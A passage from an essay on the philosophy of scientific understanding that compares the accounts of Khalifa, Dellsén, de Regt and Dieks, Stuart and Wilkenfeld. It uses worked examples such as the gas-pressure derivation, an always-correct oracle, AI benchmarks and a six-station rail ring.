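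Páez could reply that how much a person needs to know depends on what she is trying to explain. A person who knows only about e can understand why greenhouse gases have a warming effect. But to understand why the Earth has warmed since the middle of the twentieth century, she also needs to know that a brighter sun or a less reflective surface would have warmed it. Otherwise she can't say why scientists blame the gases rather than one of these other causes. Grimm's coffee example involves a similar contrast, since he describes the coffee as spilling *rather than* staying upright. To understand why one outcome occurred rather than another, a person often needs to know about causes that were not at work. This makes the second step of Páez's argument more plausible for the warming of the past century than for the general effect of greenhouse gases.

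Philosophers who think the memoriser only lacks further facts could say the same of Páez's man. Baumberger replies, as Hills does, that a person can know the extra facts and still be unable to apply them. A student might learn every row of the table above and not know what to do when her teacher raises a to 0.32. But Baumberger accepts that knowledge which included the ability to apply it would be enough for understanding.

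### Starting from explanations

Some philosophers of science think that people understand things by grasping explanations of them, and that objectual understanding needs no separate theory. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén quotes Michael Strevens's "simple view" that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. Khalifa argues that philosophers can express everything of interest about scientific understanding in terms of what people know about explanations. According to Baumberger, Khalifa holds that someone understands a subject matter if she understands why a significant set of the facts about it hold.

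Global warming fits this view fairly well. A person who understands global warming can explain why greenhouse gases warm the surface and why burning coal adds to them. Baumberger accepts that much of this understanding may turn out to consist of explanations, even where we would not describe it that way. For instance, to understand *how* warming is linked to human activity, a person may need an explanation of *why* that activity speeds it up.

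Khalifa would disagree with Páez about the man who knows only the cause. Khalifa says that a person has minimal understanding of why something is so if he believes that a certain fact explains it, and this explanation is approximately true. The man correctly believes that the rise in greenhouse gases explains the warming, so he has minimal understanding. Khalifa can add that he would understand it better if he had a better explanation. Baumberger holds that even minimal understanding requires some grasp of how the warming depends on the gases. The disagreement is partly about how much a person must grasp to count as understanding. Khalifa would say that the man understands very little and Páez that he does not understand, but they could agree on what he should learn next.

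Baumberger has two arguments against reducing objectual understanding to a collection of explanations. The first is that a person could have all the explanations without seeing how they fit together. A student might be able to explain why haze cools the Earth and why carbon dioxide warms it, but treat these as unrelated topics. She would then be unable to say what happens when both change at once. Khalifa could answer that she is missing one more explanation, of why the temperature stays almost the same when both change. This is a fair reply for any particular question, but like the memoriser, she would be unable to answer the next new one. Someone who understands how the balance works can construct the explanation she needs.

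His second argument uses an example from Victor Gijsbers. Eighteenth-century biologists classified animals by their similarities, and Gijsbers treats their work as a pure science of classification, with strict standards of success but no interest in explaining anything. Their classifications let them predict, for example, whether an animal of a newly discovered species would be warm-blooded. Baumberger thinks they had some understanding of the animal kingdom, even though they could not say why any animal had its features. If so, objectual understanding does not always require understanding-why.

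Khalifa could say that these biologists had well-organised knowledge and that understanding came later, with the theory of evolution. The example is also awkward for anyone who thinks that understanding a subject always means grasping how its parts *depend* on one another, because fur and warm blood may go together without either depending on the other. Baumberger avoids this problem by allowing that people can understand a subject partly by grasping similarities.

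### Dellsén's dependency models

Dellsén keeps the emphasis on dependence but drops the requirement of explanation. On his account, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive "dependency model" of it, or of the parts of it that matter in the context. He defines a model as any structure of information together with a key that matches its parts to parts of the phenomenon. A dependency model represents what the phenomenon depends on, what depends on it, and what is connected to it in neither way. Being able to represent the model by a set of propositions is enough, and no special kind of mental picture is required.

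The better the model, the better the person's understanding, although there may be a trade-off between accuracy and comprehensiveness. The climate equation inaccurately treats the whole surface as having a single temperature, and it leaves out the oceans. But it represents how temperature depends on sunlight, reflectivity and greenhouse gases, so on Dellsén's account anyone who grasps it has some understanding of the climate. Whether that is enough to count as *understanding the climate* depends on who is asking. A school class would probably set a lower threshold than a team of climate scientists.

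In most cases a good dependency model also provides explanations, since we usually explain things by citing what they depend on. Dellsén and Khalifa therefore disagree mainly about information that one thing does *not* depend on another. Dellsén's best example is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which he takes from Peter Lipton. If heavy objects fell with greater acceleration than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should accelerate more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also accelerate faster. The pair can't do both, so heavier objects do not accelerate faster.

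Lipton thought that this argument gives us understanding because it shows that acceleration *must* be independent of mass. Dellsén thinks it is enough to show that acceleration is independent of mass, whether or not it must be. His example is the sun and the moon, which look nearly the same size from the Earth because the sun's diameter is about 400 times the moon's and the sun is about 400 times as far away. Neither apparent size depends on the other, though people once suspected a connection. This could have been otherwise, but learning that there is no connection still improves our understanding. In both examples, we improve our dependency model by leaving out an arrow that we might have drawn.

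Khalifa replies that Galileo's argument gives us only "proto-understanding". The argument rules out one group of possible explanations of why bodies accelerate as they do, which helps anyone comparing explanations, but it does not supply a correct one. Dellsén answers that most people judge that we gain at least a little real understanding, and that in Lipton's version of the story nobody is comparing explanations. He agrees that the gain is modest, because we still do not know what the acceleration depends on.

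Defenders of the explanation-first view have a more direct reply, which Dellsén does not discuss. A heavy stone and a light one dropped together land together if air resistance is negligible. A person who has followed Galileo's argument can explain why by pointing out that the stones' acceleration does not depend on their mass. She can therefore explain at least one feature of falling bodies, which is all that the explanation-first view requires. Dellsén would have to argue that her explanation merely restates the fact about the stones in more general terms.

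This reply does not work for facts that have no explanation at all. Kvanvig imagines a system in which an electron has an equal chance of going left or right. It goes left, and nothing explains why it went left rather than right. Dellsén thinks that we understand the system better once we know that its path was a matter of chance. Khalifa denies that the path is inexplicable. In his view, the set-up explains the outcome as long as a different set-up would have given the electron a different chance of going left. He relies on a criterion from Christopher Hitchcock, on which a fact A is relevant to why E happened rather than F, given the background conditions B, if

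P(E | A & B & (E or F)) ≠ P(E | B & (E or F)).

In words, learning A must change the probability of E, once we already know B and know that either E or F happened.

Dellsén responds by changing the example. Suppose the electron could have passed through either of two processes, each giving it the same chance of going left. Learning which process it passed through doesn't change the probability, so by Hitchcock's criterion, which process it was is irrelevant to why the electron went left. But Dellsén thinks we would understand the event better if we knew which process it was. This is a clever way to satisfy the formula, though it relies on a judgement about an artificial case, and Khalifa could say that we have only learned one more fact about the electron.

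Dellsén also gives an example that does not involve chance. The fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetic forces, is about 1/137. Physicists have to measure it because no accepted theory explains its value. If the value has no explanation, a physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than a colleague who was still unsure. That seems right, but both physicists can already explain much of electromagnetism. The example therefore supports the claim that someone can *improve* her understanding without gaining an explanation more strongly than the claim that she could understand a subject without any explanations.

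Dellsén's remaining example is Niels Bohr's proposal that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain fixed orbits, each with its own energy. An electron that jumps between orbits gains or loses a fixed amount of energy, which explains why hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths. Bohr did not explain why the orbits were fixed. Dellsén concludes that Bohr improved our understanding of the atom by using it to explain something else, the light, rather than by explaining the atom itself. Strevens or Khalifa might object that atoms give off this light, so Bohr did explain a feature of the atom. The climate equation raises the same issue. It explains the temperature of the ground using the atmosphere's emissivity, which it does not explain, but we would naturally say that a person who grasps the equation has learned something about how the atmosphere works.

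Even if all of Dellsén's examples succeed, they do not refute the claim that understanding-why is a local form of objectual understanding. Dellsén thinks Galileo's argument gives us some understanding of falling bodies but no understanding of why they accelerate as they do. Páez can accept this, just as someone who thinks every square is a rectangle can accept that some rectangles are not squares. The examples do count against Khalifa's reduction, which requires every case of objectual understanding to consist of understanding-why.

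Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation*, reaches a conclusion similar to Dellsén's. He argues that theoretical models that show only how something could happen give us understanding, although they do not strictly explain anything. The volcano calculation is arguably of this kind, since it shows how an eruption could cool the Earth by a degree but leaves open whether any eruption has done so.

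Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, accept Dellsén's central idea but argue that his account does not ensure that the dependences a person grasps are suitably related to scientific models, and that he overlooks how often scientific understanding involves awareness of a model's limits. The climate equation illustrates the second problem. Two students could follow the same dependences in the equation to work out that the haze would cool the surface by 1 K. If one takes this as a forecast for the next large eruption, while the other knows that the equation leaves out feedbacks and the slow response of the oceans, the second student understands the climate better.

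## De Regt and Dieks on why a heated gas presses harder

Dellsén and Khalifa disagree about what a person has to grasp to understand something. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2003), two Dutch philosophers of physics, ask instead what scientists have to be able to do with a theory. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, they wanted an account that fits how scientists work and how ideas of understanding have varied through history. The journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2005.

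One of their examples is a gas in a sealed container, such as the air in a steel drum. When heated, the gas presses harder on the walls. According to the kinetic theory, the gas consists of many molecules moving in all directions, and heating it makes them move faster. Faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without writing down an equation. For de Regt and Dieks, this ability makes the theory intelligible to her, so she can use it to understand how the gas behaves.

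### Two criteria

The paper turns this idea into two linked criteria:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
2. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations".

A qualitative consequence gives the direction or kind of a change, such as a rise in pressure, but not its size. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, trace the approach to Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg wrote in 1927 that we understand a physical theory when we can think through its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and have seen that it never leads to contradictions.

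De Regt reworded both criteria in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). Lawler's review, *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, quotes the new versions. Under the new first criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. De Regt also defines intelligibility more generally, as the value that scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easier for them to use. The main qualities are that they can visualise the theory, that it appeals to causes and that it unifies different phenomena. Meeting the old second criterion is now one way for a theory to be intelligible. De Regt labels this criterion CIT1, and Khalifa, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, takes the subscript to suggest that there may be others.

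In the earlier version, which uses "if", an intelligible theory is enough to make understanding a phenomenon possible, but scientists might also understand it without one. The change to "if and only if" in the later version makes such a theory necessary as well.

Lawler points out that de Regt is mainly concerned with understanding-why and does not discuss objectual understanding. But the gas example involves something very similar. To understand why the pressure rose, the physicist has to see how the parts of the kinetic theory combine, including the speed of the molecules, the force of their blows and the size of the container. If she sees this, she can also work out what happens when someone squeezes the gas instead of heating it.

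### From harder blows to a doubled pressure

The qualitative argument does not show how much the pressure rises. To find out, imagine N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V. For one molecule and one wall, let u be the part of the molecule's speed that carries it straight towards the wall.

1. The molecule bounces back as fast as it came, so each blow changes its momentum by 2mu.
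2. Before it can hit the same wall again it has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2L. It therefore strikes the wall u/(2L) times a second.
3. Multiplying these two results gives the average force of this molecule on the wall, mu²/L.
4. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall, L², gives a pressure of Nm⟨u²⟩/V. The angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules.
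5. The molecules move equally in all three dimensions, so ⟨u²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, where v is a molecule's full speed.

The pressure is therefore

p = Nm⟨v²⟩/(3V).

The derivation ignores collisions between molecules, which do not change the result in a thin gas.

Suppose every molecule now moves √2 times as fast, or about 41 per cent faster. Each blow is then √2 times as hard (step 1), and the blows are √2 times as frequent (step 2). Since √2 × √2 = 2, the pressure doubles. The temperature in kelvin is proportional to ⟨v²⟩, so it doubles too, for example from 300 K (27°C) to 600 K (327°C).

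| Change | Force of each blow | Blows per second on each square centimetre | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the gas from 300 K to 330 K | 5% harder | 5% more | 10% higher |
| Halve the volume at the same temperature | Unchanged | Twice as many | Twice as high |
| Heat the gas from 300 K to 330 K and let the volume grow by 20% | 5% harder | 13% fewer | 8% lower |
| Replace helium with the same number of argon atoms at the same temperature | About 3.2 times as hard | Just under a third as many | Unchanged |

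A physicist can predict the direction of the first two changes in her head. In the third, the molecules move faster, which raises the pressure, but they also have more room, which lowers it. In the fourth, argon atoms are ten times as heavy as helium atoms but move more slowly. She can see without calculating that two effects oppose each other in both of these cases, but she needs the formula to find out which is larger or whether they cancel exactly.

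On the other hand, a student could memorise the formula and calculate every pressure in the table without knowing why it contains the square of the speed. One factor of v comes from how hard each molecule hits the wall and the other from how often it hits. Someone who has followed the qualitative argument already has both factors, even if she has never seen the formula. The student who can only calculate does not meet de Regt and Dieks's second criterion.

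### Newton's gravity and the skills of physicists

Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who is using it. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, de Regt (2018) briefly summarizes his view by writing that theories are intelligible if scientists "have the skills to use those theories in fruitful ways". The explanation of why a heated gas presses harder is easy to follow for anyone who has thought about balls bouncing off walls, but a person without this background would have to take each step on trust.

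Newton's theory of gravity shows how intelligibility can change over time. Newton proposed in 1687 that all bodies attract one another with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but he could not explain how the sun pulls on the Earth through empty space. Many of his contemporaries expected to explain every motion by bodies pushing on one another. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens agreed that the planets move as if an inverse-square force drew them towards the sun, but he found mutual attraction without a mechanism absurd. On the contextual view, the theory became intelligible because later physicists learned it as students and became used to reasoning with forces that act at a distance. They could see at once, for example, that if the Earth were further from the sun, the pull would be weaker and the year longer.

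Standards have changed in other ways too. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, thought the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. This test worked well for many phenomena, but it failed with quantum theory, whose particles do not behave like parts of a machine. Erwin Schrödinger still wanted physicists to be able to visualise what the theory described. De Regt and Dieks infer that mechanical models and mental pictures help in some periods and fields, but that understanding requires neither.

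They treat two rival theories of explanation in the same way. According to Salmon and others, we explain a phenomenon by tracing its causes. Friedman held that we understand the world better when we derive many phenomena from a few principles, which leaves fewer independent phenomena to accept as brute facts. Krenn and colleagues report that de Regt and Dieks regard such techniques as "tools for understanding".

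A physicist can use both tools on the gas. She can trace the causes from the flame, through the moving molecules, to the wall of the drum. She can also notice that the same picture explains the effects of heating and squeezing a gas, and how a smell spreads through a still room. Either tool can help her recognise what follows from the kinetic theory. If both are tools, philosophers do not have to choose one as the essence of understanding.

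Salmon's followers need not accept this compromise. They think causes explain because they bring things about, and they would add that a cause does so whether or not anyone finds it useful to think about. De Regt and Dieks's account shows how causal and unifying explanations can both help people understand, but it does not settle which facts an explanation must cite to be correct.

### An oracle that is always right

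Krenn and colleagues introduce de Regt and Dieks's theory of scientific understanding with a thought experiment from the literature about an oracle whose predictions are never wrong. The oracle might predict the outcome of every experiment in particle physics and the products of every chemical reaction. Scientists would find it very useful, but they would also want to see where its predictions come from and get a sense of what would happen in particular cases.

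Suppose a scientist asks the oracle for the pressure in the steel drum at 330 K. The oracle gives her the correct figure, but she has no idea why it is higher than at 300 K, and she has to ask again about every other temperature. Even perfectly accurate predictions are therefore not enough for understanding.

The example becomes less clear-cut if she asks many questions. After a hundred answers she will probably notice that the pressure always rises with the temperature, and she may then roughly guess the next answer. If so, she has started to form her own theory, with the oracle's answers as data, much like the results of an experiment. De Regt and Dieks can accept this, because they claim only that the predictions alone do not give her understanding, and that she gains it to the extent that she can do without the oracle.

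Krenn and colleagues apply this test to computers. In 2022 they regarded AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, as an oracle. They expected it to transform biochemistry and thought people might gain new understanding, in de Regt and Dieks's sense, with its help, but not directly from it. Similarly, if a computer found a material that revolutionised batteries, they say, chemists would have made a great discovery but would lack understanding until they could apply the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

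One of their real cases shows how people can get from a prediction to understanding. A computer search for stable forms of ammonia under high pressure found an unexpected crystal. An ammonia molecule has one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, but this crystal had alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers connected this result to a process they already knew from acid-base chemistry, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another and both become electrically charged. They named it spontaneous ionisation, and chemists can now apply the idea to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

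A calculator programmed with the formula for pressure would also be an oracle for someone who does not know how the formula works, but it would only save time for a physicist who knows. Whether a device is an oracle therefore depends on what its user understands.

### Qualitative inference and what-if questions

Páez reads de Regt and Dieks as giving an account of counterfactual reasoning, the ability to answer what-if questions. The gas example suggests this reading, because the physicist reasons about what happens if someone heats the gas. But the wording of their criterion does not suggest it, because the criterion requires scientists to recognise consequences *of a theory* and does not mention changes in the world or alternatives to what actually happened.

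De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, similarly says that understanding "consists in the ability" to predict, with the help of a theory, how a system will behave. A prediction can be about what would have happened as well as what will happen. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, present counterfactual reasoning as a result of intelligibility. They think scientists who can reason qualitatively about a model also become able to manipulate it and to predict what the target would do in counterfactual scenarios.

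A person can also use either ability without the other. A physicist can see from the kinetic theory that a gas at rest presses equally on every wall of a small box. This is a qualitative consequence of the theory, but she can see it without imagining any change. The student who has memorised the formula can correctly answer a what-if question by saying exactly what the pressure would have been at 330 K, but only through the kind of calculation that the criterion excludes.

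De Regt and Dieks are therefore best read as describing qualitative inference, which normally enables people to answer what-if questions. If Páez is mistaken, the mistake makes little difference in ordinary cases, because scientists often work out what a theory implies by supposing that something changes. It matters more for machines, which might answer a great many what-if questions by exact calculation.

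### Could Huygens understand Newton?

Steffen Ducheyne, a philosopher and historian of science, tests the contextual account on Huygens's response to Newton. The two men had different world views and different ideas of what counts as a proper explanation, but he argues that scientists who differ in these ways can still understand each other's theories, both qualitatively and quantitatively. He concludes that de Regt and Dieks ask for too much when they make understanding depend on a match between scientists' skills and a theory's qualities.

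This objection is not quite fair to the 2005 wording. De Regt and Dieks wrote that a theory is intelligible *if* scientists can recognise its consequences, so a scientist who could not do this might still understand. The objection fits the 2017 version better, because that version makes an intelligible theory necessary for understanding a phenomenon.

De Regt could also distinguish between understanding a theory and using it to understand a phenomenon. On this view, Huygens understood Newton's theory but did not use it to understand gravity, because he knew what followed from Newton's law but did not think that the law explained why bodies fall. Similarly, a modern chemist can work out what an eighteenth-century believer in phlogiston would have predicted about a burning candle without thinking that phlogiston explains the flame.

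This is a reasonable description of Huygens, but it creates a difficulty for the contextual account. Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens by the second criterion if he could recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them. It is less clear that the theory was intelligible to him if intelligibility is the value that scientists place on a theory's useful qualities, since it lacked the quality he cared about most. Newton is an even harder case, because nobody was better at using the theory, yet he too told a correspondent that it was absurd to suppose that one body could act on another across empty space.

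"Intelligible" seems to have two meanings here. Newton's critics called a theory intelligible if it described a kind of process they could accept, while De Regt and Dieks call a theory intelligible if scientists can reason with it. The history of gravity is good evidence that intelligibility in the first sense varies between periods. It is weaker evidence about the second sense, because Huygens and Newton could both reason with the theory while objecting to what it seemed to imply.

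### How much should depend on context?

Khalifa's more general worry is that calling a theory intelligible may tell us very little about it, because the 2017 definition lets almost anything count. Simplicity, scope, familiarity, causes, mechanisms and mental pictures can all make a theory intelligible if the relevant scientists value them. Khalifa thinks de Regt has a good answer in CIT1, since all these qualities serve the same purpose, helping scientists recognise consequences without exact calculation. De Regt interprets nearly three centuries of physics in this way.

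Khalifa is less satisfied with the other requirements. He suspects that "just-so stories", explanations invented to fit the facts, could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. De Regt makes such stories harder to rule out by treating consistency and agreement with the evidence as values that scientists may rank and apply differently, rather than as strict rules.

The second criterion gives de Regt a partial reply. Suppose someone explains the rising pressure by saying that gas particles dislike heat and push to escape it. This fits the observation but has no obvious consequences for a gas squeezed at a constant temperature. A theory with so few characteristic consequences gives scientists little to recognise. But the reply doesn't exclude more elaborate inventions. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle suggested that particles of air might be like tiny coiled springs.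 Anyone can see without calculation that such air would push back when squeezed. De Regt accepts that idealised and even fictional theories can provide understanding, so he cannot dismiss the springs just because they do not exist.

It is also unclear what it means for an explanation to rest on a theory, or how much theory it needs. De Regt rejects intelligent design, the view that a designer produced living things, because scientists cannot use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the evidence. But he accepts that psychology and sociology rely on loosely defined theoretical principles. Khalifa doubts that these fields are obviously in a better position than intelligent design.

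The gas example makes this problem more precise. Long before physicists accepted the kinetic theory, they knew from experiments that the pressure of a gas in a closed container rises with its temperature. A boiler operator might know this law without ever having heard of molecules. He can see without calculating that the gas in a hotter drum will press harder on the walls, so the law seems intelligible to him. Does he understand why the pressure rises?

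Zhao and Wang would be sympathetic to the operator, since they argue in *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding* that experiments and phenomenological laws, which describe regularities without giving the underlying mechanism, can provide explanatory understanding, and that de Regt is wrong to insist on a theory. Lawler points out that CIT1 commits de Regt to the controversial claim that citing a correlation can provide understanding. A natural compromise is that the operator understands a little. He can predict the effect of heating, but he would need a second law to explain why squeezing the gas has a similar effect, and even then he would not see what the two laws have in common.

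The direction of an explanation raises a related problem. An engineer who sees the needle rise on a drum's pressure gauge can infer that the gas inside has become hotter, as easily as she can infer the pressure from the temperature. But the rise in pressure did not heat the gas. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with a flagpole and its shadow. We can work out the pole's height from the shadow's length, yet most people deny that the shadow explains the height. Khalifa reports that de Regt accepts that the shadow does explain it in some contexts. That position is consistent, but it gives up a distinction between inferring and explaining that most people want to keep. De Regt could have kept it by following Khalifa's suggestion to require a correct explanation first and then ask whether scientists find the theory behind it intelligible.

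*Understanding Physics* (2021) objects instead that de Regt's theory leaves out what-questions. For the gas, one such question is what temperature is. According to the kinetic theory, it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion. Learning this arguably improves a student's understanding of a hot gas as much as learning to predict the pressure does.

### Following an explanation and constructing one

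Some philosophers deny that skills have anything to do with understanding. J. D. Trout argues that genuine understanding requires an approximately true belief, enough background knowledge and a reliable way of forming the belief. In *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), de Regt replies to Trout and Hempel that the pragmatic side of explanation, which concerns what people can do with it, is crucial to achieving science's epistemic aims. A person may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of moving air to its pressure, and know the conditions around an aeroplane's wing. De Regt thinks she understands why the plane stays up only if she can also construct the explanation.

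Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, agrees that Trout's conditions are too weak but thinks that de Regt demands too much. Newman imagines someone who can follow an explanation of why a plane stays up, and sees that the conclusion follows, but is hopeless at producing such arguments himself. He surely understands why the plane stays up, even without that skill. Newman also considers an explanation from NASA, that a wing turns the flow of air in one direction and gets lift in the opposite direction. To calculate the lift, an engineer has to add up the pressure at every point on the surface, and few people who can follow the explanation could do that.

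This objection is good if de Regt requires people to derive results from a theory, but much less effective against CIT1, which does not require anyone to calculate the lift. A passenger who has followed NASA's explanation can probably see that a wing which turns more air downwards will receive more lift, and this is enough to show that he can use the explanation qualitatively. If he can't see even that, he probably didn't follow it. Newman anticipates this reply and doubts that it leaves de Regt with realistic examples, since many scientific explanations are mathematically complex. The heated gas example shows that people can see some consequences of a mathematical theory without the mathematics, though physicists may find fewer such consequences in more advanced theories.

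Newman's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that de Regt describes how to recognise people who understand but does not explain what understanding is. Lawler similarly suggests that when scientists recognise a theory's consequences, they show that it is intelligible to them, but this recognition isn't what makes it intelligible. Hills's list of abilities faced the same difficulty. De Regt could reply that understanding is simply an ability, with no further state behind it. His 2015 statement that it "consists in" an ability suggests this answer, but Lawler finds that he tends to conflate what understanding is with what people need to acquire it.

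### Testing people and machines

If understanding is an ability, examiners should be able to test it. In 2024, Barman, Caron, Claasen and de Regt proposed a benchmark for measuring how well a person or a machine understands a phenomenon. As Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, reports, they hold that "scientific understanding is an ability" and that examiners should measure it by what people and machines do. The degree of understanding depends on how far the candidate

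- has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon;
- can produce explanations of it that are consistent and fit the evidence;
- can draw many correct and relevant conclusions about what would happen if things were different.

An examiner could apply this to the steel drum by asking what produces the pressure of a gas, why it rises when someone heats the drum, and what would happen if the lid could slide. The hot gas would push a sliding lid outwards until the pressures inside and outside balanced again. A candidate who had memorised a textbook might answer the first two questions and fail the third, so a good test would include many questions that are not in any textbook.

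The benchmark differs from the earlier criteria in two ways. It counts correct what-if answers directly, as well as explanations, which supports the view that de Regt regards the two as different. It also does not require the candidate to reach the answers without exact calculation. That requirement makes sense for people, who must reason qualitatively when they cannot do the sums in their heads. It would be odd to penalise a computer for calculating quickly, and an examiner who saw only the answers could not tell whether it had.

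On the benchmark, an oracle that only predicts would do very well on what-if questions but would offer no explanations. If it could also give good explanations, it might score highly on everything. That would not contradict the original thought experiment, which concerns the scientists who *use* the oracle, because a machine could in principle understand gases while its users understood nothing about them.

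Stuart denies that current machines can have what he calls pragmatic understanding, which he bases on skills rather than mere abilities. A person with perfect eyesight can see more detail than someone with slightly worse sight, but she does not understand more. A radiologist who has learned to spot a tumour in an x-ray does understand something that the rest of us do not. She acquired her skill through practice, uses it for a particular task and has some control over it. On Stuart's account, someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly for her own goals, and deserves credit for acquiring them. The system can be a piano, a laboratory organism or a theory such as quantum mechanics.

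Stuart objects to all three of Barman and colleagues' conditions. Several philosophers deny that the algorithms scientists use have representations of phenomena, and it is unclear whether behavioural tests could reveal such representations in a machine. A machine might also produce explanations and answer what-if questions through an ability that it never had to master as a skill.

Stuart argues against machine understanding on the grounds that an agent deserves credit for a skill only if it is responsible for having it. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it. When AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, it isn't aware of what a protein is. Stuart adds that algorithms are sets of rules and do not perform intentional actions. He acknowledges that this is contentious, and for this paper he adopts the majority view among philosophers of AI that current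 and near-future systems cannot bear responsibility. He infers that they lack pragmatic understanding and any explanatory or objectual understanding that requires such skills. People can still use AI as a tool or collaborator to develop their own skills.

Stuart does not argue for the majority view, so his conclusion is only as secure as that view. It is also open to question whether understanding requires credit. Swampman never practised anything, so he deserves no credit for what he can explain, yet Kvanvig thinks he has understanding. Stuart himself allows that an adult who learns a new traffic sign without effort may have an unusual, non-praiseworthy kind of pragmatic understanding.

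Stuart's stronger reason for excluding machines is that skills involve intentional control. Barman and colleagues could reply that their tests cover the control that matters for science, because a candidate that can adapt its explanation of the heated drum to a sliding lid, a leak or a different gas can direct what it knows towards a new problem. Stuart would answer that this is only behaviour, and that an intentional action has to come from purposes or reasons about the outside world. De Regt and Dieks's criteria were not meant to settle whether a machine could have these, which is a question about minds in general.

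## Wilkenfeld's account, tested on a rail map

De Regt and Dieks tie understanding to what scientists can do with a theory. But people also understand things they have no theory of, such as a friend, a painting or the layout of a town. Daniel Wilkenfeld, who took part in the experiments on Becky and Rebecca, wanted an account that covers all these cases. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), he argues that to understand a thing is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways.

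Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, quotes the official definition in full. A speaker in a context C truly says that a thinker T understands an object o if and only if T meets these conditions:

1. T has a mental representation of o.
2. T could modify it "in small ways" to produce another representation of o, and could do so in the alternative situations that matter in C.
3. Having the new representation enables T to make effective inferences about o, or to manipulate o effectively.

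The context also sets the standard for what counts as effective.

### What the definition requires

Wilkenfeld's notion of a representation is very broad. According to Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), it covers any computational structure that has content and that the mind can transform, including theories and mental pictures. Someone can follow Galileo's argument about a light stone tied to a heavy one without having a theory of gravity, so Kelp thinks de Regt and Dieks wrongly exclude her. But she does have a mental picture of two connected stones, which she can think of first as two objects and then as one.

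A person makes a small modification when she corrects a minor error in her representation or applies it to a new case. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, gives the example of a husband who can imagine his wife in a new situation and predict her reaction because he understands her. If he expects her to be happy that he has reorganised the kitchen and she is angry, he has not understood her. The requirement that he could do this in other relevant situations is meant to exclude people who succeed only by luck.

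The standard for understanding varies with the context. Wilkenfeld imagines a pupil who scored 4 out of 5 in Advanced Placement calculus, an American high-school exam. An employer looking for a summer intern could truly say that she understands calculus, while a leading mathematics department looking for a professor could truly deny it. If the same department were considering her as a student, there might be no clear answer.

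Wilkenfeld is inclined to let the speaker's context set the standard for understanding. Søndergaard prefers the context of the person assessing the statement. In his example, a child says he understands coffee because he knows it comes out of a machine and his parents are cranky without it. Fifteen years later he loves coffee, cares about how the water affects its taste, and takes the statement back. If the child's context set the standard, the statement was true and he has nothing to take back. The example gives Søndergaard some support, although the adult may mean only that he wouldn't say it now.

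### Why the manipulation must be mental

Wilkenfeld starts from the observation that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it. But people understand many things they cannot affect, such as the orbit of Mercury or the history of the Comanche, and a toddler can turn on a television by pressing the right button without understanding the television at all. Because understanding is a state of mind, Wilkenfeld concludes that a person only needs to be able to perform the manipulations in thought.

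This also allows for people who understand more than they can show. Wilkenfeld points out that American universities make allowances for dyslexic students, who cannot always do the tasks that teachers expect of someone who understands the material. By contrast, a student who copies all her neighbour's answers performs perfectly without understanding. Søndergaard uses a similar case against Petri Ylikoski, who thinks that we assess people's understanding by judging their performance, without guessing about their internal representations.

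### Six stations on a ring

Six stations, A to F, stand on a ring, and trains run in both directions. Rosa has memorised the best route between each pair of stations as a separate string of names, 15 in all. Mark has memorised only the six links: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–A. On an ordinary day they give equally good directions, although Mark may need a moment to think.

Engineers close the link between A and B. Rosa knows only the direct route from A to B, so she is stuck. In his head, Mark removes that link from the ring and sees that a passenger can still get to B through F, E, D and C. If the engineers also close the link between D and E, he can work out that the network has split in two and that nobody can get from A to C by train.

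Mark meets Wilkenfeld's conditions. He can modify his representation of the network by removing a link, and use the modified version to work out the detour. Rosa can also modify her representation, for example by crossing out every route that uses the closed link, but the shorter list does not help her get to B. By the standards of a passenger who wants to get home, Mark understands the network and Rosa does not. An engineer planning repairs might say that neither understands it, since they know nothing about the signals or the track.

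Rosa has all of Mark's information. Six of her 15 routes connect neighbouring stations, so her list contains every link on his map. If she noticed this and joined these short routes together, she could find the detour too. She resembles the memoriser of the Comanche's history, who could repeat all the facts but could not work out anything new from them. She might be able to turn her list into a map after an hour with a pencil, but that would be a large modification, so on Wilkenfeld's definition she would not understand the network until she had done it. It is hard to say exactly how small a modification has to be.

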